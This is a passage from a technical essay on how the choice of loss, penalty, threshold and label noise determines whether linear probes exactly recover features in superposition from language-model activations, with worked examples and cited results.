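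*Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss* (2019) points out that nobody knows this limit in advance, and studies a method that lowers λ gradually during training. Hastie and colleagues instead compute the optimum for every λ. Between breakpoints, the weights are linear functions of 1/λ. In the running example, they are (1 + 0.1/λ, 1 − 0.1/λ) for λ between 0.1 and 0.2, and they stop changing when λ falls to 0.1, where they reach (2, 0). On 200 simulated points with a nonlinear SVM, their algorithm computed all 632 steps of the path in 1.44 seconds, while a standard solver took 9.28 seconds for ten values of λ.

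A probe can recover the active features exactly without being the hard-margin solution, and one guarantee covers both losses. The hard-margin solution has zero loss and a penalty of λ/(2γ²), so the minimum of the objective is at most λ/(2γ²). A probe that misclassifies any state has an average loss of at least q, the probability of the rarest state. The penalised probe is therefore exact whenever λ is below 2qγ². In the running example, this bound is 0.05, well below the actual limits of 0.3 and 1.03. Like the guarantee for ridge regression, it has little practical use when the rarest state is extremely rare.

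### Heavy penalties

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) fits hinge and logistic probes to language-model activations, along with a probe whose direction is the difference between the class means. If the two classes are equally frequent, a heavily penalised hinge probe has this direction too. Once the penalty is large enough that every state has ys < 1, each α_i equals P_i, and w is the difference between the class means divided by 2λ. The hinge probe reaches this direction at a finite λ, which is 13.9 in the running example, whereas ridge and logistic probes only approach it as λ → ∞.

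The optimal intercept is then not unique. At λ = 30, every intercept from −1 to 0.07 gives the same objective value, but the probe is exact only if the intercept lies between −0.083 and −0.01. Whether the probe is exact therefore depends on which optimum the solver returns. If the feature is active less than half the time, a heavy penalty on w drives the hinge intercept to −1 and the weights towards zero, so the probe eventually predicts that the feature is inactive on every input.

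### States that no probe separates

When the hulls overlap, every probe has some loss, and the hinge and squared hinge distribute it differently. As λ falls to zero, the hinge probe minimises the total shortfall, and Hastie and colleagues show that it has the largest margin among the probes that do so. This does not necessarily minimise the number of errors, but one large shortfall adds no more to the hinge loss than many small ones with the same total. The squared hinge gives large shortfalls much more weight, so minimising it can introduce several small errors to reduce one large one.

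In the earlier one-dimensional example, the feature is active at activation 1 (49 per cent of inputs) and inactive at 0 (50 per cent) and at M (1 per cent). The best linear rule is wrong only at M.

With no penalty, the hinge probe is w = 2, c = −1 as long as M is below 49. Activation M pushes the weight down with a gradient of size 0.01M, and activation 1 can push it up with a gradient of size at most 0.49. The error rate stays at the unavoidable 1 per cent, even though the score at M may be close to 100. The squared hinge probe starts to miss activation 1 at M = 21, the same point as squared loss. The two fits are identical because the losses differ only when a state scores beyond 1 on its correct side, and no state does. Logistic loss, whose slope levels off for large errors like that of hinge loss, fails at about M = 26.

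When the hinge loss fails, it fails more completely than the squared hinge. Above M = 49, the hinge probe's optimal weight is zero and every input scores −1, so no threshold brings the error rate below 49 per cent. Between M = 21 and M = 51, the squared hinge probe has an error rate of 50 per cent at the natural threshold, but it still scores activation 1 higher than activation 0, so a lower threshold brings the error rate back to 1 per cent.

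### What the software minimises

The penalised objective is convex and has a single optimal w, so any solver run to convergence should find the same weights. The squared hinge has a continuous slope, but its curvature jumps at ys = 1. *LIBLINEAR* (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2008), a widely used library for linear classifiers, therefore applies Newton's method with a substitute for the second derivative. The substitute affects the speed of the fit but not the optimum.

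The conventions for λ and the intercept affect the optimum. LIBLINEAR minimises half of ‖w‖² plus C times the summed loss over n examples, which corresponds to λ = 1/(Cn) for the average loss, so at a fixed C the penalty weakens as the dataset grows. The library fits no intercept by default, because Fan and colleagues consider it to make little difference for high-dimensional data. In the model x = Φz, however, the empty state has activation zero, so without an intercept it scores 0 and lies on every probe's decision boundary.

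scikit-learn's *LinearSVC*, which runs on LIBLINEAR, fits an intercept by default, with squared hinge loss and C = 1. But it appends a constant 1 to each activation and penalises the intercept like any other weight. The optimum then depends on where the activations lie relative to the origin.

Suppose we add 10 to every activation in the one-coordinate example, giving values of 10, 11 and 21. If the intercept is unpenalised, the shift changes nothing, and the squared hinge probe is still exact for λ below 1.5. If the intercept is penalised, the probe first fails when λ reaches about 0.016, because a good boundary needs an intercept near −21, which adds a large penalty to the objective. Fifty examples in the true proportions give λ = 0.02 at C = 1, so the default fit misses all 15 examples at activation 11, which are 30 per cent of the data. Centring the activations reduces the problem, as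 does the option intercept_scaling, which replaces the appended 1 with a larger constant B and divides the penalty on the intercept by B². With B = 10 the same fit is exact.

Borobia and colleagues note that a threshold of 1/2 does not mean the same thing for a ridge prediction, a logistic probability and a hinge score, which matters when comparing losses. For a ridge probe with 0 and 1 targets, or for a logistic probability, 1/2 is the natural boundary. A hinge score of 1/2 is on the active side, halfway between the boundary at 0 and the margin at 1. In the one-coordinate example with λ = 0.25, the hinge probe gives activation 1 a score of 0.2, so it is exact with a threshold of 0 but misses 30 per cent of inputs with a threshold of 1/2.

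## General conditions under which a surrogate finds the exact map

With a small enough penalty, logistic, hinge and squared hinge losses all give an exact probe for feature 1 of the running example, but squared loss does not. The standard theory of surrogate losses does not predict this difference, because its guarantee covers all four losses. The guarantee assumes the predictor can be any function of the activation, whereas a linear probe's score must be affine.

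### Classification calibration

Let ℓ(u) be the surrogate loss at u = ys, and let r be the probability that the label is "active" when the activation is x. If every label is right and the activation determines the feature, r is 0 or 1. It lies in between when some labels are wrong or when states with different labels share an activation. A predictor that can be any function has a free choice of score at each activation, so its best score s minimises

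rℓ(s) + (1 − r)ℓ(−s).

The error rate is lowest when s is positive for r above 1/2 and negative for r below it. A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever r is not 1/2, a score that is 0 or has the wrong sign cannot minimise this expression. Minimising a calibrated loss over all functions therefore also minimises the error rate.

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proves that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at 0. The slope of the expression at s = 0 is (2r − 1)ℓ′(0). If r is above 1/2, this slope is negative, so some positive score is better than 0, and by convexity every negative score is worse. All four surrogates meet the condition. A loss with a corner at 0 may not meet it, even if the loss always decreases. For example, if the loss is e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0, the best score is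 0 for every r between 1/3 and 2/3.

Bartlett and colleagues also bound the excess error rate (the amount above the minimum) in terms of the excess surrogate risk, extending a comparison Zhang published in 2004. The last column shows their bounds for an excess surrogate risk of 0.01.

| Loss | Best score | Best score at r = 0.7 | Excess error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2r − 1 | 0.4 | at most 0.10 |
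| Logistic | ln(r/(1 − r)) | 0.85 | at most 0.14 |
| Hinge | 1 if r > 1/2, −1 if r < 1/2 | 1 | at most 0.01 |
| Squared hinge | 2r − 1 | 0.4 | at most 0.10 |

### Why the guarantee lapses for linear probes

If all labels are right and the activation determines the feature, the best unrestricted score under squared loss is the label itself, −1 or 1. An affine score can match it only if linear value recovery is possible, and not every feature in superposition can meet this condition. In the running example, the best affine score for feature 1 has an average squared loss of 0.54, while the unrestricted minimum is 0. This excess guarantees only that the error rate is at most 74 per cent. The score's actual error rate is 20 per cent, although an exact probe exists.

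Hinge and squared hinge loss are minimized when the score is at least 1 for an active feature and at most −1 for an inactive one. If the feature is separable, scaling up an exact probe enough gives every input such a score. Scaling up the same probe also brings the average logistic loss arbitrarily close to 0.

*Surrogate Losses in Passive and Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2012) assumes throughout that the class of allowed functions contains the unrestricted optimum, and warns that this is often a very strong assumption. With squared loss and a parametric class such as the affine functions, this assumption forces r to have a parametric form.

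More recent work bounds the error rate for a chosen class of predictors. These H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the class, include a correction called the minimizability gap. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) describes it as the difference between the best average loss within the class and the average of the best losses at each point separately:

gap = min over probes of E[ℓ(ys)] − E[min over probes of the expected loss at x].

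An affine score with unlimited weights can take any value at any single activation, so the second term is the unrestricted minimum. For feature 1 in the running example, the gap is 0.54 under squared loss and 0 under the other three losses. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that, under general assumptions, any bound of this kind must include these gaps. The guarantee for a squared-loss probe with unlimited weights is therefore as weak as before.

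*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) proves that hinge losses are the only surrogates that reliably lead to the best rule in a restricted family, but the theorem does not carry over to linear probes. It restricts the regions that a rule may label positive and otherwise lets the scores have any shape. If the family consists of monotone rules, for example, the scores include every non-decreasing function between −1 and 1, even a step. A linear probe's score is affine, so it cannot be a step. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the hinge probe missed the best linear rule once the exceptional activation M exceeded 49.

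### A certificate of exact recovery

The guarantee that a small enough average hinge or squared loss rules out errors extends to other convex losses and to any class of predictors. A convex loss with a negative slope at 0 is at least ℓ(0) for every u ≤ 0. Each wrong state of probability p therefore adds at least pℓ(0) to the average, and the other states cannot offset this because the loss is never negative. If p_min is the probability of the rarest state, a probe is exact whenever its average loss is below p_min ℓ(0). The limits are

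- p_min ln 2 for logistic loss;
- p_min for hinge and squared hinge loss;
- p_min/4 for squared loss with 0/1 labels and a threshold of 1/2.

The logistic condition implies that a probe classifies all n equally weighted training examples correctly if its summed loss on them is below ln 2.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example p_min is 0.1, so the logistic limit is 0.069. The score a(2x₁ − 1) is exact for every positive a, but its average logistic loss is below this limit only when a exceeds about 2.4. The gap between the condition and exactness grows with the number of states. If every combination of at most five features out of 1,000 is equally likely, the condition requires an average logistic loss below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

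The certificate nevertheless gives general conditions under which training finds an exact probe. Suppose the feature is separable and the loss is convex, has a negative slope at 0 and tends to 0 as u grows. Scaling up an exact probe then brings the average loss arbitrarily close to 0. Any training procedure that drives the average loss towards its lowest possible value therefore eventually brings it below p_min ℓ(0), and the probe is exact from then on. Logistic, hinge and squared hinge losses meet the conditions on the loss. Squared loss does not, because it rises again once u exceeds 1.

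*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) makes the stronger claim that, on separable data, a convex loss leads to zero errors if and only if it is calibrated. The running example is a counterexample, because the data are separable and squared loss is calibrated but still leads to errors. The claim needs the extra condition that the loss tends to 0 for large correct scores.

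A similar argument covers a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on logistic loss. Let γ be the largest margin, and scale the hard-margin probe so that ys is at least a in every state. Its average loss is below e^(−a) and its penalty is λa²/(2γ²). The fitted probe's objective can be no higher. Setting a = ln(3/p_min) shows that the fitted probe is exact when

λ ≤ 2γ²p_min(ln 2 − 1/3)/ln²(3/p_min).

This gives 0.0016 in the running example, where the probe actually stays exact up to about 0.11.

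### When the best probe makes errors

If no exact probe exists, a convex surrogate can lead to far more errors than necessary. Let ν be the error rate of the best linear probe. Ben-David and colleagues show that, however small ν is, the surrogate's optimum can be wrong on almost every input. Their construction has four activations on a line:

| Activation | Label | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
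| −1 | active | ν/2 |
| −δ | inactive | (1 − ν)/2 |
| δ | active | (1 − ν)/2 |
| 1 | inactive | ν/2 |

The rule "active above 0" is wrong only at −1 and 1. Because the data are symmetric, an intercept of 0 is optimal, and the average loss for a weight w is

νℓ(−w) + (1 − ν)ℓ(δw).

The slope of the average loss at w = 0 is ℓ′(0)[(1 − ν)δ − ν]. Since ℓ′(0) is negative, the slope is positive and the optimal weight is negative when δ is below ν/(1 − ν). The probe then classifies only the two outer activations correctly. With ν at 1 per cent, this happens under all four surrogates once the outer activations are more than 99 times as far from the boundary as the inner ones.

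A margin limits the error rate of the hinge-optimal probe. Suppose some probe's scores s lie between −B and B, with ys ≥ 1 on all but a share ν of inputs. Each exception has a hinge loss of at most B + 1, and the other inputs have none. The lowest average hinge loss is therefore at most (B + 1)ν, which also bounds the error rate of the hinge-optimal probe. If the activations have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, the condition ys ≥ 1 corresponds to a margin of at least 1/B.

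Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below half of (B + 1)ν, up to a cap of 1/2, so hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee for a convex loss. Under squared hinge loss, the worst-case error rate is at least ν(B − 1)²/128, up to a cap of 1/8, and squared loss has the same quadratic dependence on B. With ν = 0.00001 and B = 1,000, hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 1 per cent, while the squared hinge probe has an error rate of at least 7.8 per cent on some distribution. Logistic loss behaves like hinge loss for large B.

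### Probes trained on noisy labels

Human annotators and labelling models make mistakes, so a feature can be separable while its training labels are not. Suppose each label flips independently with probability ρ, below 1/2. The flips do not change the best verdict at any activation, but the best unrestricted score now takes exactly two values, which are ±(1 − 2ρ) for squared and squared hinge loss, ±ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) for logistic loss, and ±1 for hinge loss. An affine score can match these values only if linear value recovery is possible. Without label noise, this strict condition applied only to squared loss.

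Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, study boosting, which combines simple classifiers by a weighted vote and so produces a score that is linear in their outputs. Their theorem covers every convex, non-increasing loss that has a continuous derivative, has a negative slope at 0 and tends to 0 as u grows. This includes the logistic and squared hinge losses. For any such loss and any noise rate ρ between 0 and 1/2, there is a set of four examples that some linear score classifies correctly, but the linear score that minimizes the expected loss under noisy labels misclassifies two of them.

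All four examples are active, and the score has no intercept:

- one at (1, 0), the "large-margin" example;
- two at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers";
- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller".

The score x₁ is positive on every example. But a long weight vector along the first axis gives (1, 0) a high score, which produces a large loss whenever that example's label flips. The noise therefore limits the first weight, leaving the three examples near the origin with low scores. Increasing the second weight raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, so the optimum misclassifies the penalizers.

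With γ = 0.05 and 10 per cent noise, the optimal logistic weights are about (2.92, 3.54). These weights give the penalizers a score of −0.03, so the probe misclassifies half the examples. The theorem excludes hinge loss because of its corner, but it also fails on the same examples, with weights (1, 3.8) and a penalizer score of −0.14.

An intercept does not remove the problem. If we add the mirror image of each example, with activation −x and the opposite label, the data become symmetric, so an intercept of 0 is optimal. The probe still gets half the examples wrong.

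Long and Servedio also tested examples with 21 binary features, which are closer to the model x = Φz. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes some of these examples as penalizers, in which 5 of the first 11 features and 6 of the last 10 agree with the label, so a simple majority vote is right by a single feature. With 10 per cent label noise, LogitBoost, which uses logistic loss, had an average training error of 30 per cent after 100 rounds. Majority vote would have an error of about 10 per cent, because it would be wrong only on the flipped labels.

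Under squared loss, by contrast, symmetric label noise does not change any of a ridge probe's classifications when data is unlimited, with or without a penalty. Flipping 0/1 labels with probability ρ changes the expected target from z to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)z. This multiplies both the covariance between the activation and the label and the ridge weights by 1 − 2ρ. Every score s becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)s, which is above 1/2 exactly when s is. However, with γ = 0.05, squared loss gets the penalizers wrong even when all the labels are clean.

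### How far the worst cases reach

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) reply in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the linear model class causes the failure, rather than the loss or the algorithm. Long and Servedio had given a compatible explanation: if the predictor can be any function, it can classify every example with equally low confidence, so no flipped label incurs an especially large loss. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects later restatements of the theorem, many of which omit the restriction to linear scores. However, this is little help to someone training a linear probe, since a richer model would no longer test for a linear readout.

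The order of the quantifiers matters more for probes. The theorem fixes the noise rate first and then chooses γ small enough to cause failure. Long and Servedio note that the theorem does not settle whether convex losses can tolerate noise rates that depend on γ. They can in the four-example construction, where, with γ fixed at 0.05, the logistic probe is exact for noise rates up to about 7.4 per cent and the hinge probe up to about 9.7 per cent.

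For hinge loss, the argument behind the certificate gives a general guarantee of this kind. With noise, the expected loss of a state is lowest at u = 1, where it equals 2ρ, and it is at least 1 for any u ≤ 0. A probe that misclassifies a state of probability p therefore has an average loss of at least 2ρ + p(1 − 2ρ). An exact probe with u ≥ 1 everywhere and an average u of ū has an average loss of ρ(1 + ū). The unpenalised hinge optimum is therefore exact whenever

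ρ(ū − 1) < p_min(1 − 2ρ).

In the running example, the score 2x₁ − 1 has ū = 5, so the guarantee covers noise up to 2.4 per cent, but the score remains optimal up to 8.3 per cent. The value of ū is large when a few states lie far out on the correct side, so long feature directions such as φ2 reduce the noise that the guarantee covers.

Collecting several labels for each example also helps. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, first consider linear scores without an intercept. They prove that for any margin-based convex loss of the usual kind, there are noisy data on which the best possible rule is linear, but the loss-minimising weight vector is almost perpendicular to that rule's. They then replace each label with the majority vote of m independent labels. As m grows, the error rate tends to the minimum, provided that the class contains an optimal rule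 and the loss tends to 0 for large correct scores. Squared loss again does not meet the condition on the loss.

In the four-example construction, three labels per example are enough if each is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority label is then wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, which is below the limits for both the logistic and the hinge probe. Asking the same labelling model three times does not help if it makes the same mistake each time.

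Squared loss can even be the better choice under stronger assumptions about the activations. Mai and Liao cite results that it is optimal for high-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, with or without a ridge penalty. Logistic loss can do better in their own more general model, but that model requires linearly independent factor directions, which excludes superposition.

### Failure conditions by loss

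The table assumes unlimited data and each loss's natural threshold. "No exact map" gives the point where each unpenalised probe starts to make avoidable errors in the one-dimensional example with an exceptional activation at M. "Restricted class" refers to a separable feature with clean labels and no penalty.

| Loss | No exact map | Restricted class | Penalty | Symmetric label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
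| Squared | M ≈ 21 | Can fail; exact if the average loss is below p_min/4 | Can cause errors or remove them | Same verdicts as with clean labels |
| Logistic | M ≈ 26 | Exact once the average loss is below p_min ln 2 | Exact for small enough λ | Can fail at any positive rate if the margin is small enough |
| Hinge | M = 49 | Exact at the optimum | Exact for small enough λ | Can fail at any positive rate if the margin is small enough |
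| Squared hinge | M ≈ 21 | Exact at the optimum | Exact for small enough λ | Can fail at any positive rate if the margin is small enough |

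## Thresholds, rare features and recovery of all features at once

The failure conditions in the last table apply at each loss's natural threshold. A probe that fails at that threshold can be made exact by changing the threshold if its weight vector w has the right direction, but not otherwise.

### Telling the two faults apart

Comparing the lowest score of any active state with the highest score of any inactive state shows whether the threshold or the direction is wrong. If the lowest active score is higher, every threshold between the two scores is exact, and the midpoint leaves the most room on both sides. Otherwise no threshold is exact, and the direction is wrong.

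The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common summary of the ordering. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen active input scores higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every active state scores higher than every inactive one, ignoring states with zero probability. If there are finitely many states, an exact threshold then exists. But the AUROC does not depend on the intercept, so it cannot show whether the fitted threshold is exact.

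The AUROC can improve while the error rate gets worse, as it does with the earlier ridge probes for feature 1. Without a penalty, one inactive state scores higher than one active state. Each makes up 20 per cent of its class, so 4 per cent of active–inactive pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.96. With λ = 2 the AUROC rises to 1, but the error rate at a threshold of 1/2 rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

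An AUROC just below 1 does not show that a probe can detect a rare feature reliably. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 10,000, and 0.1 per cent of inactive inputs score above all the active ones while the rest score below them. The AUROC is then 0.999, but a threshold low enough to catch every active input produces ten false alarms for each correct detection. The error rate is lowest with a threshold above all the scores, which never detects the feature.

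### The difference-of-means probe

As the penalty grows, the directions of ridge and logistic probes approach the difference between the class means. The difference-of-means probe uses that difference as its direction, and its usual threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means. For feature 1 in the running example, the active mean is (5, 0.8) and the inactive mean is (0, 0.2), so the direction is (5, 0.6).

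| State | Feature 1 | Score 5x₁ + 0.6x₂ | Verdict at the midpoint, 12.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | inactive | 0 | inactive |
| (0, 1) | inactive | 0.6 | inactive |
| (1, 0) | active | 5 | inactive |
| (1, 1) | active | 5.6 | inactive |
| (11, 1) | active | 55.6 | active |

The direction orders all five states correctly, and any threshold between 0.6 and 5, such as 2.8, recovers the feature exactly. But the probe sets its threshold at the midpoint of the means, (2.5, 0.5), which scores 12.8. It therefore misses (1, 0) and (1, 1), which make up 30 per cent of inputs. As with the heavily penalised logistic probe, the state (11, 1) makes the threshold too high.

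In the model x = Φz, the difference between the means is

δ = φ_i + Σ_{j≠i} [P(j active | i active) − P(j active | i inactive)] φ_j.

The direction therefore includes every feature whose frequency changes when feature i is active. Feature 2 is active in 40 per cent of the active inputs and none of the inactive ones, and feature 3 in 80 and 20 per cent, so δ = φ1 + 0.4φ2 + 0.6φ3 = (5, 0.6). If the features are independent, the sum vanishes and δ is the feature's own direction, however common or rare each feature is. The midpoint threshold is then

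½‖φ_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} p_j φ_i·φ_j,

where p_j is the frequency of feature j. The second term is the average interference. With equal frequencies, this is the threshold that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use in their guarantee for random states, so that guarantee also covers difference-of-means probes fitted to unlimited data.

### How rarity moves the intercept

Let π again be the frequency of the target feature. Under squared loss, the intercept makes the average score equal to π, and the mean scores of the two classes differ by w·δ. It follows that the mean score is

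- π + (1 − π)w·δ over the active inputs;
- π − πw·δ over the inactive inputs.

Without a penalty, w·δ equals the R² of the fit. For a rare feature, active inputs then score about R² on average and inactive ones about 0. If R² is well below 1/2, as it is for most features when leverage is low, a threshold of 1/2 misses typical active inputs even if the direction is exact.

A penalty makes rarity matter even when there is no interference. Suppose the activation is a single number, 0 when the feature is inactive and 1 when it is active. Without a penalty, every loss can give an exact probe for any π. But the total loss on active inputs is proportional to π and the penalty is not, so a value of λ that is harmless for a common feature can make the probe miss a rare one. The table gives the value of λ at which the probe first misses the active inputs. As before, the penalty is λw² for squared loss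 and (λ/2)w² for the others.

| Frequency π | Squared | Logistic | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00095 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.000066 | 0.0020 |

For squared loss the limit is π(1 − π)/(1 − 2π). For squared hinge loss it is twice that, but only because the convention for λ differs. The two fits are the same here, since no score exceeds its target. For logistic loss the limit is π/(2 ln((2 − 3π)/π)), which falls faster than π. Under a heavy penalty, the logistic intercept approaches the log-odds of the feature, ln(π/(1 − π)), which is −6.9 at π = 0.001, and w must outweigh that intercept to detect the feature. The squared-hinge intercept goes no lower than −1 in this example, so a much smaller w is enough.

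### What class weighting changes

Researchers often compensate for a feature's rarity by multiplying the loss on active examples by (1 − π)/π, which gives both classes the same total weight. With this weighting, the boundary in the single-number example is at 0.5 for every λ under all three losses.

If a feature is separable, weighting does not change which probes have zero hinge or squared hinge loss. It also does not change the largest-margin separator, which a probe trained with logistic loss approaches as the penalty goes to zero.

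When the classes overlap and the log-odds are linear in the activation, weighting the classes changes only the intercept of an unpenalised logistic probe. Multiplying the losses on active examples by a constant a adds ln a to the score. At π = 0.001, giving the two classes equal total weight adds 6.9, so the probe flags any input whose true probability of having the feature is above 0.1 per cent, rather than above 50 per cent. This may be right for a monitor when a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, but it raises the error rate.

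Under squared loss, weighting can also change the direction, (S + λI)⁻¹δ, because S is then the weighted average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Suppose feature 1 is active on only 5 per cent of inputs, but the states of the running example keep their relative frequencies within each class. The unpenalised scores are then as follows.

| Weights | (0, 0) inactive | (0, 1) inactive | (1, 0) active | (1, 1) active | (11, 1) active | Error rate at 1/2 | Lowest error rate at any threshold |
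|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.170 | 1.116 | 3% | 0% |
| Equal for both classes | 0.191 | 0.593 | 0.235 | 0.636 | 1.068 | 20% | 1% |

Without weights, only the fit's threshold is wrong, and any threshold between 0.075 and 0.106 gives exact recovery. Giving the two classes equal total weight restores the original fit, for which no threshold is exact. All the variance in the first coordinate comes from the active class, so giving that class more weight makes the coordinate look noisier, and the fit relies on it less. The direction is exact only while the active states carry less than about 7.4 per cent of the total weight. The order of the scores is therefore worth checking before and after weighting, since a threshold is much easier to correct than a direction.

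### Getting every feature right on the same input

If each of 10,000 features has a probe that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the expected number of errors per input is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the errors are independent, the chance that an input has no errors is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

An error rate of 0.1 per cent may not even show that the probes have learned anything. If ten of the 10,000 features are active on each input, probes that never detect any feature make ten errors per input. Their error rate is also 0.1 per cent, but they never recover the active set.

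The average error rate does not determine how often all the probes are right at once. If all 10,000 probes were wrong on the same 0.1 per cent of inputs, they would all be right on the other 99.9 per cent. Without assumptions about how errors cluster, the average error rate must be at most one in a million to guarantee that all the probes are right on 99 per cent of inputs.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between the expected fraction of wrong outputs and the chance that at least one is wrong. It studies a related task, in which each output indicates whether two given features are both active. The simulation has 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, with one output for every pair. In one setting, at least one output is wrong on 85 per cent of inputs, although the expected fraction of wrong outputs is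 only 7 × 10⁻²². The paper also proves that this fraction tends to zero whenever d/k grows without limit, regardless of the number of features, so the number of features matters only when every output has to be right.

### The dimensions a random code needs

Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions d are enough to recover all the features of a typical input. In their code, every entry of every direction is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d, so each direction has length close to 1. Each input has exactly k active features, chosen at random. Each feature's direction is also used as its probe, and all the probes share one threshold.

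The direction of an inactive feature is independent of the activation x, so given x, the feature's score is exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖x‖/√d. Since ‖x‖² is close to k, this standard deviation is about σ = √(k/d). An active feature's own direction contributes about 1 to its score, and the other active features add interference of size about σ.

Recovery of the whole set depends on the extreme scores. The chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), so among N independent ones the largest is near the t for which Ne^(−t²/2) = 1, which is √(2 ln N). Write

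λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)).

These are not penalties. They measure how far the extremes of the k active and m − k inactive scores lie from their means, in units of σ. The highest inactive score is then about σλ₀ and the lowest active score about 1 − σλ₁. A threshold fits between them when σ(λ₁ + λ₀) is below 1, or

d > k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

The best threshold is halfway between the two extremes, at

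1/2 + σ(λ₀ − λ₁)/2.

This is above 1/2 whenever inactive features outnumber active ones. With more inactive scores, the largest lies further above the inactive mean, so the threshold must also be further from that mean.

Li and colleagues prove a precise version of this as k and m/k both grow without limit. If d exceeds k(λ₁ + λ₀)² by any fixed percentage, the probability of recovering every feature tends to 1. If d falls short by any fixed percentage, that probability tends to 0 for every threshold shared by all the probes. They also show that below this dimension the expected number of errors grows without limit, even if each probe can depend on its own feature's direction in any way. These failure results do not apply to fitted probes, which can also adapt to the other features' directions.

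A threshold fixed at 1/2 requires σλ₀ < 1/2, which means d > 4kλ₀², or about 8k ln m. The same leading term appears in the guarantees of Ivanitskiy and colleagues and of Vompa when the interference may reach half the signal. The best threshold lowers the required d to about 2k ln m when m is far larger than k. If d is fixed and much larger than k ln k, a code that can hold m features with the best threshold can hold only about the fourth root of m with a threshold of 1/2.

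### Ten active features out of 10,000

For k = 10 and m = 10,000, λ₁ is 2.15 and λ₀ is 4.29, so the formula gives

d = 10 × (2.15 + 4.29)² ≈ 415.

At this dimension σ is 0.155. The predicted highest inactive score and lowest active score are both about 0.67, so that is the best threshold. A threshold of 1/2 would need about 737 dimensions.

The formula is asymptotic, and ten active features are too few for it to be accurate. Numerical integration of the exact score distribution for d = 415 gives the following approximate results.

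| Threshold | False alarms per input | Misses per input | Inputs with every feature right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.7 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75% |

At a threshold of 1/2, the average error rate per feature is below 0.07 per cent, but the probes correctly identify the full set of active features on only one input in a hundred. Raising the threshold without changing any weight vector increases this to three inputs in four.

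Much of the inaccuracy comes from √(2 ln N), which overestimates the extremes of small samples. Li and colleagues therefore also use the level that one of the N scores is expected to exceed. This level is 1.28 instead of 2.15 for the ten active features and 3.72 instead of 4.29 for the inactive ones, which lowers the estimate to about 250 dimensions. At that size, each input has on average about one false alarm and one miss, so most inputs still contain an error and the estimate marks the middle of the transition, not a safe number of dimensions.

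The two estimates are closer for larger codes. With 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, the first formula gives about 128,000 dimensions, while Li and colleagues place the transition near 107,000. At 164,032 dimensions, their simulation recovered every feature on 4,056 of 4,096 inputs.

### One threshold for many inputs

A threshold that separates the active features from the inactive ones on one input can fail on another. In some of his simulations, Vompa counts an input as a success if any threshold separates the two groups. Probes with a fixed common threshold can't succeed on more inputs than this and may succeed on fewer. Li and colleagues measured the difference for four logical functions of two or three features, with 1,024 active features. Choosing the threshold separately for each input, with knowledge of the right answers, reduced the number of dimensions needed for 50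 per cent success by only 2 to 7 per cent.

The number of active features, k, also varies between inputs. In the random code, a threshold chosen for the largest k leaves a wider margin on both sides when fewer features are active, because σ is smaller.

Features without probes also affect the threshold. Li and colleagues show that if these features have independent random directions, they increase the interference but do not change λ₁ or λ₀, which depend only on the features with probes. If an activation contains 30 active features and only ten have probes, the factor k in the formula is 30 instead of 10, and the required dimension triples from 415 to about 1,240. At any given d, σ is larger by a factor of √3, so the best threshold is further above 1/2 than a calculation based on the ten probed features would give.

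## Small samples and unseen combinations of features

The optima derived so far apply to a probe trained on every admissible state in its true proportion. In practice, a researcher has a sample of labelled activations that lacks many combinations of features. A probe can minimise its loss on this sample and still be wrong on the missing combinations.

### Separating a few examples proves little

A linear probe with an intercept can fit any labels on up to d + 1 activations in d dimensions, provided that the activations are in general position. Points in general position have no special alignment, such as three on a line or, when d is at least 3, four in a plane. A probe on 1,000-dimensional activations can therefore separate 1,001 such examples even if their labels are random.

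For larger samples, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts the labellings that a hyperplane can separate. Suppose we add one point to n others. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a small shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension from the problem. If N(n, d) is the number of separable labellings, it follows that

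N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1).

Cover solves this recurrence for hyperplanes through the origin, and *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives the version with an intercept, which acts as one extra dimension:

N(n, d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d} C(n − 1, i),

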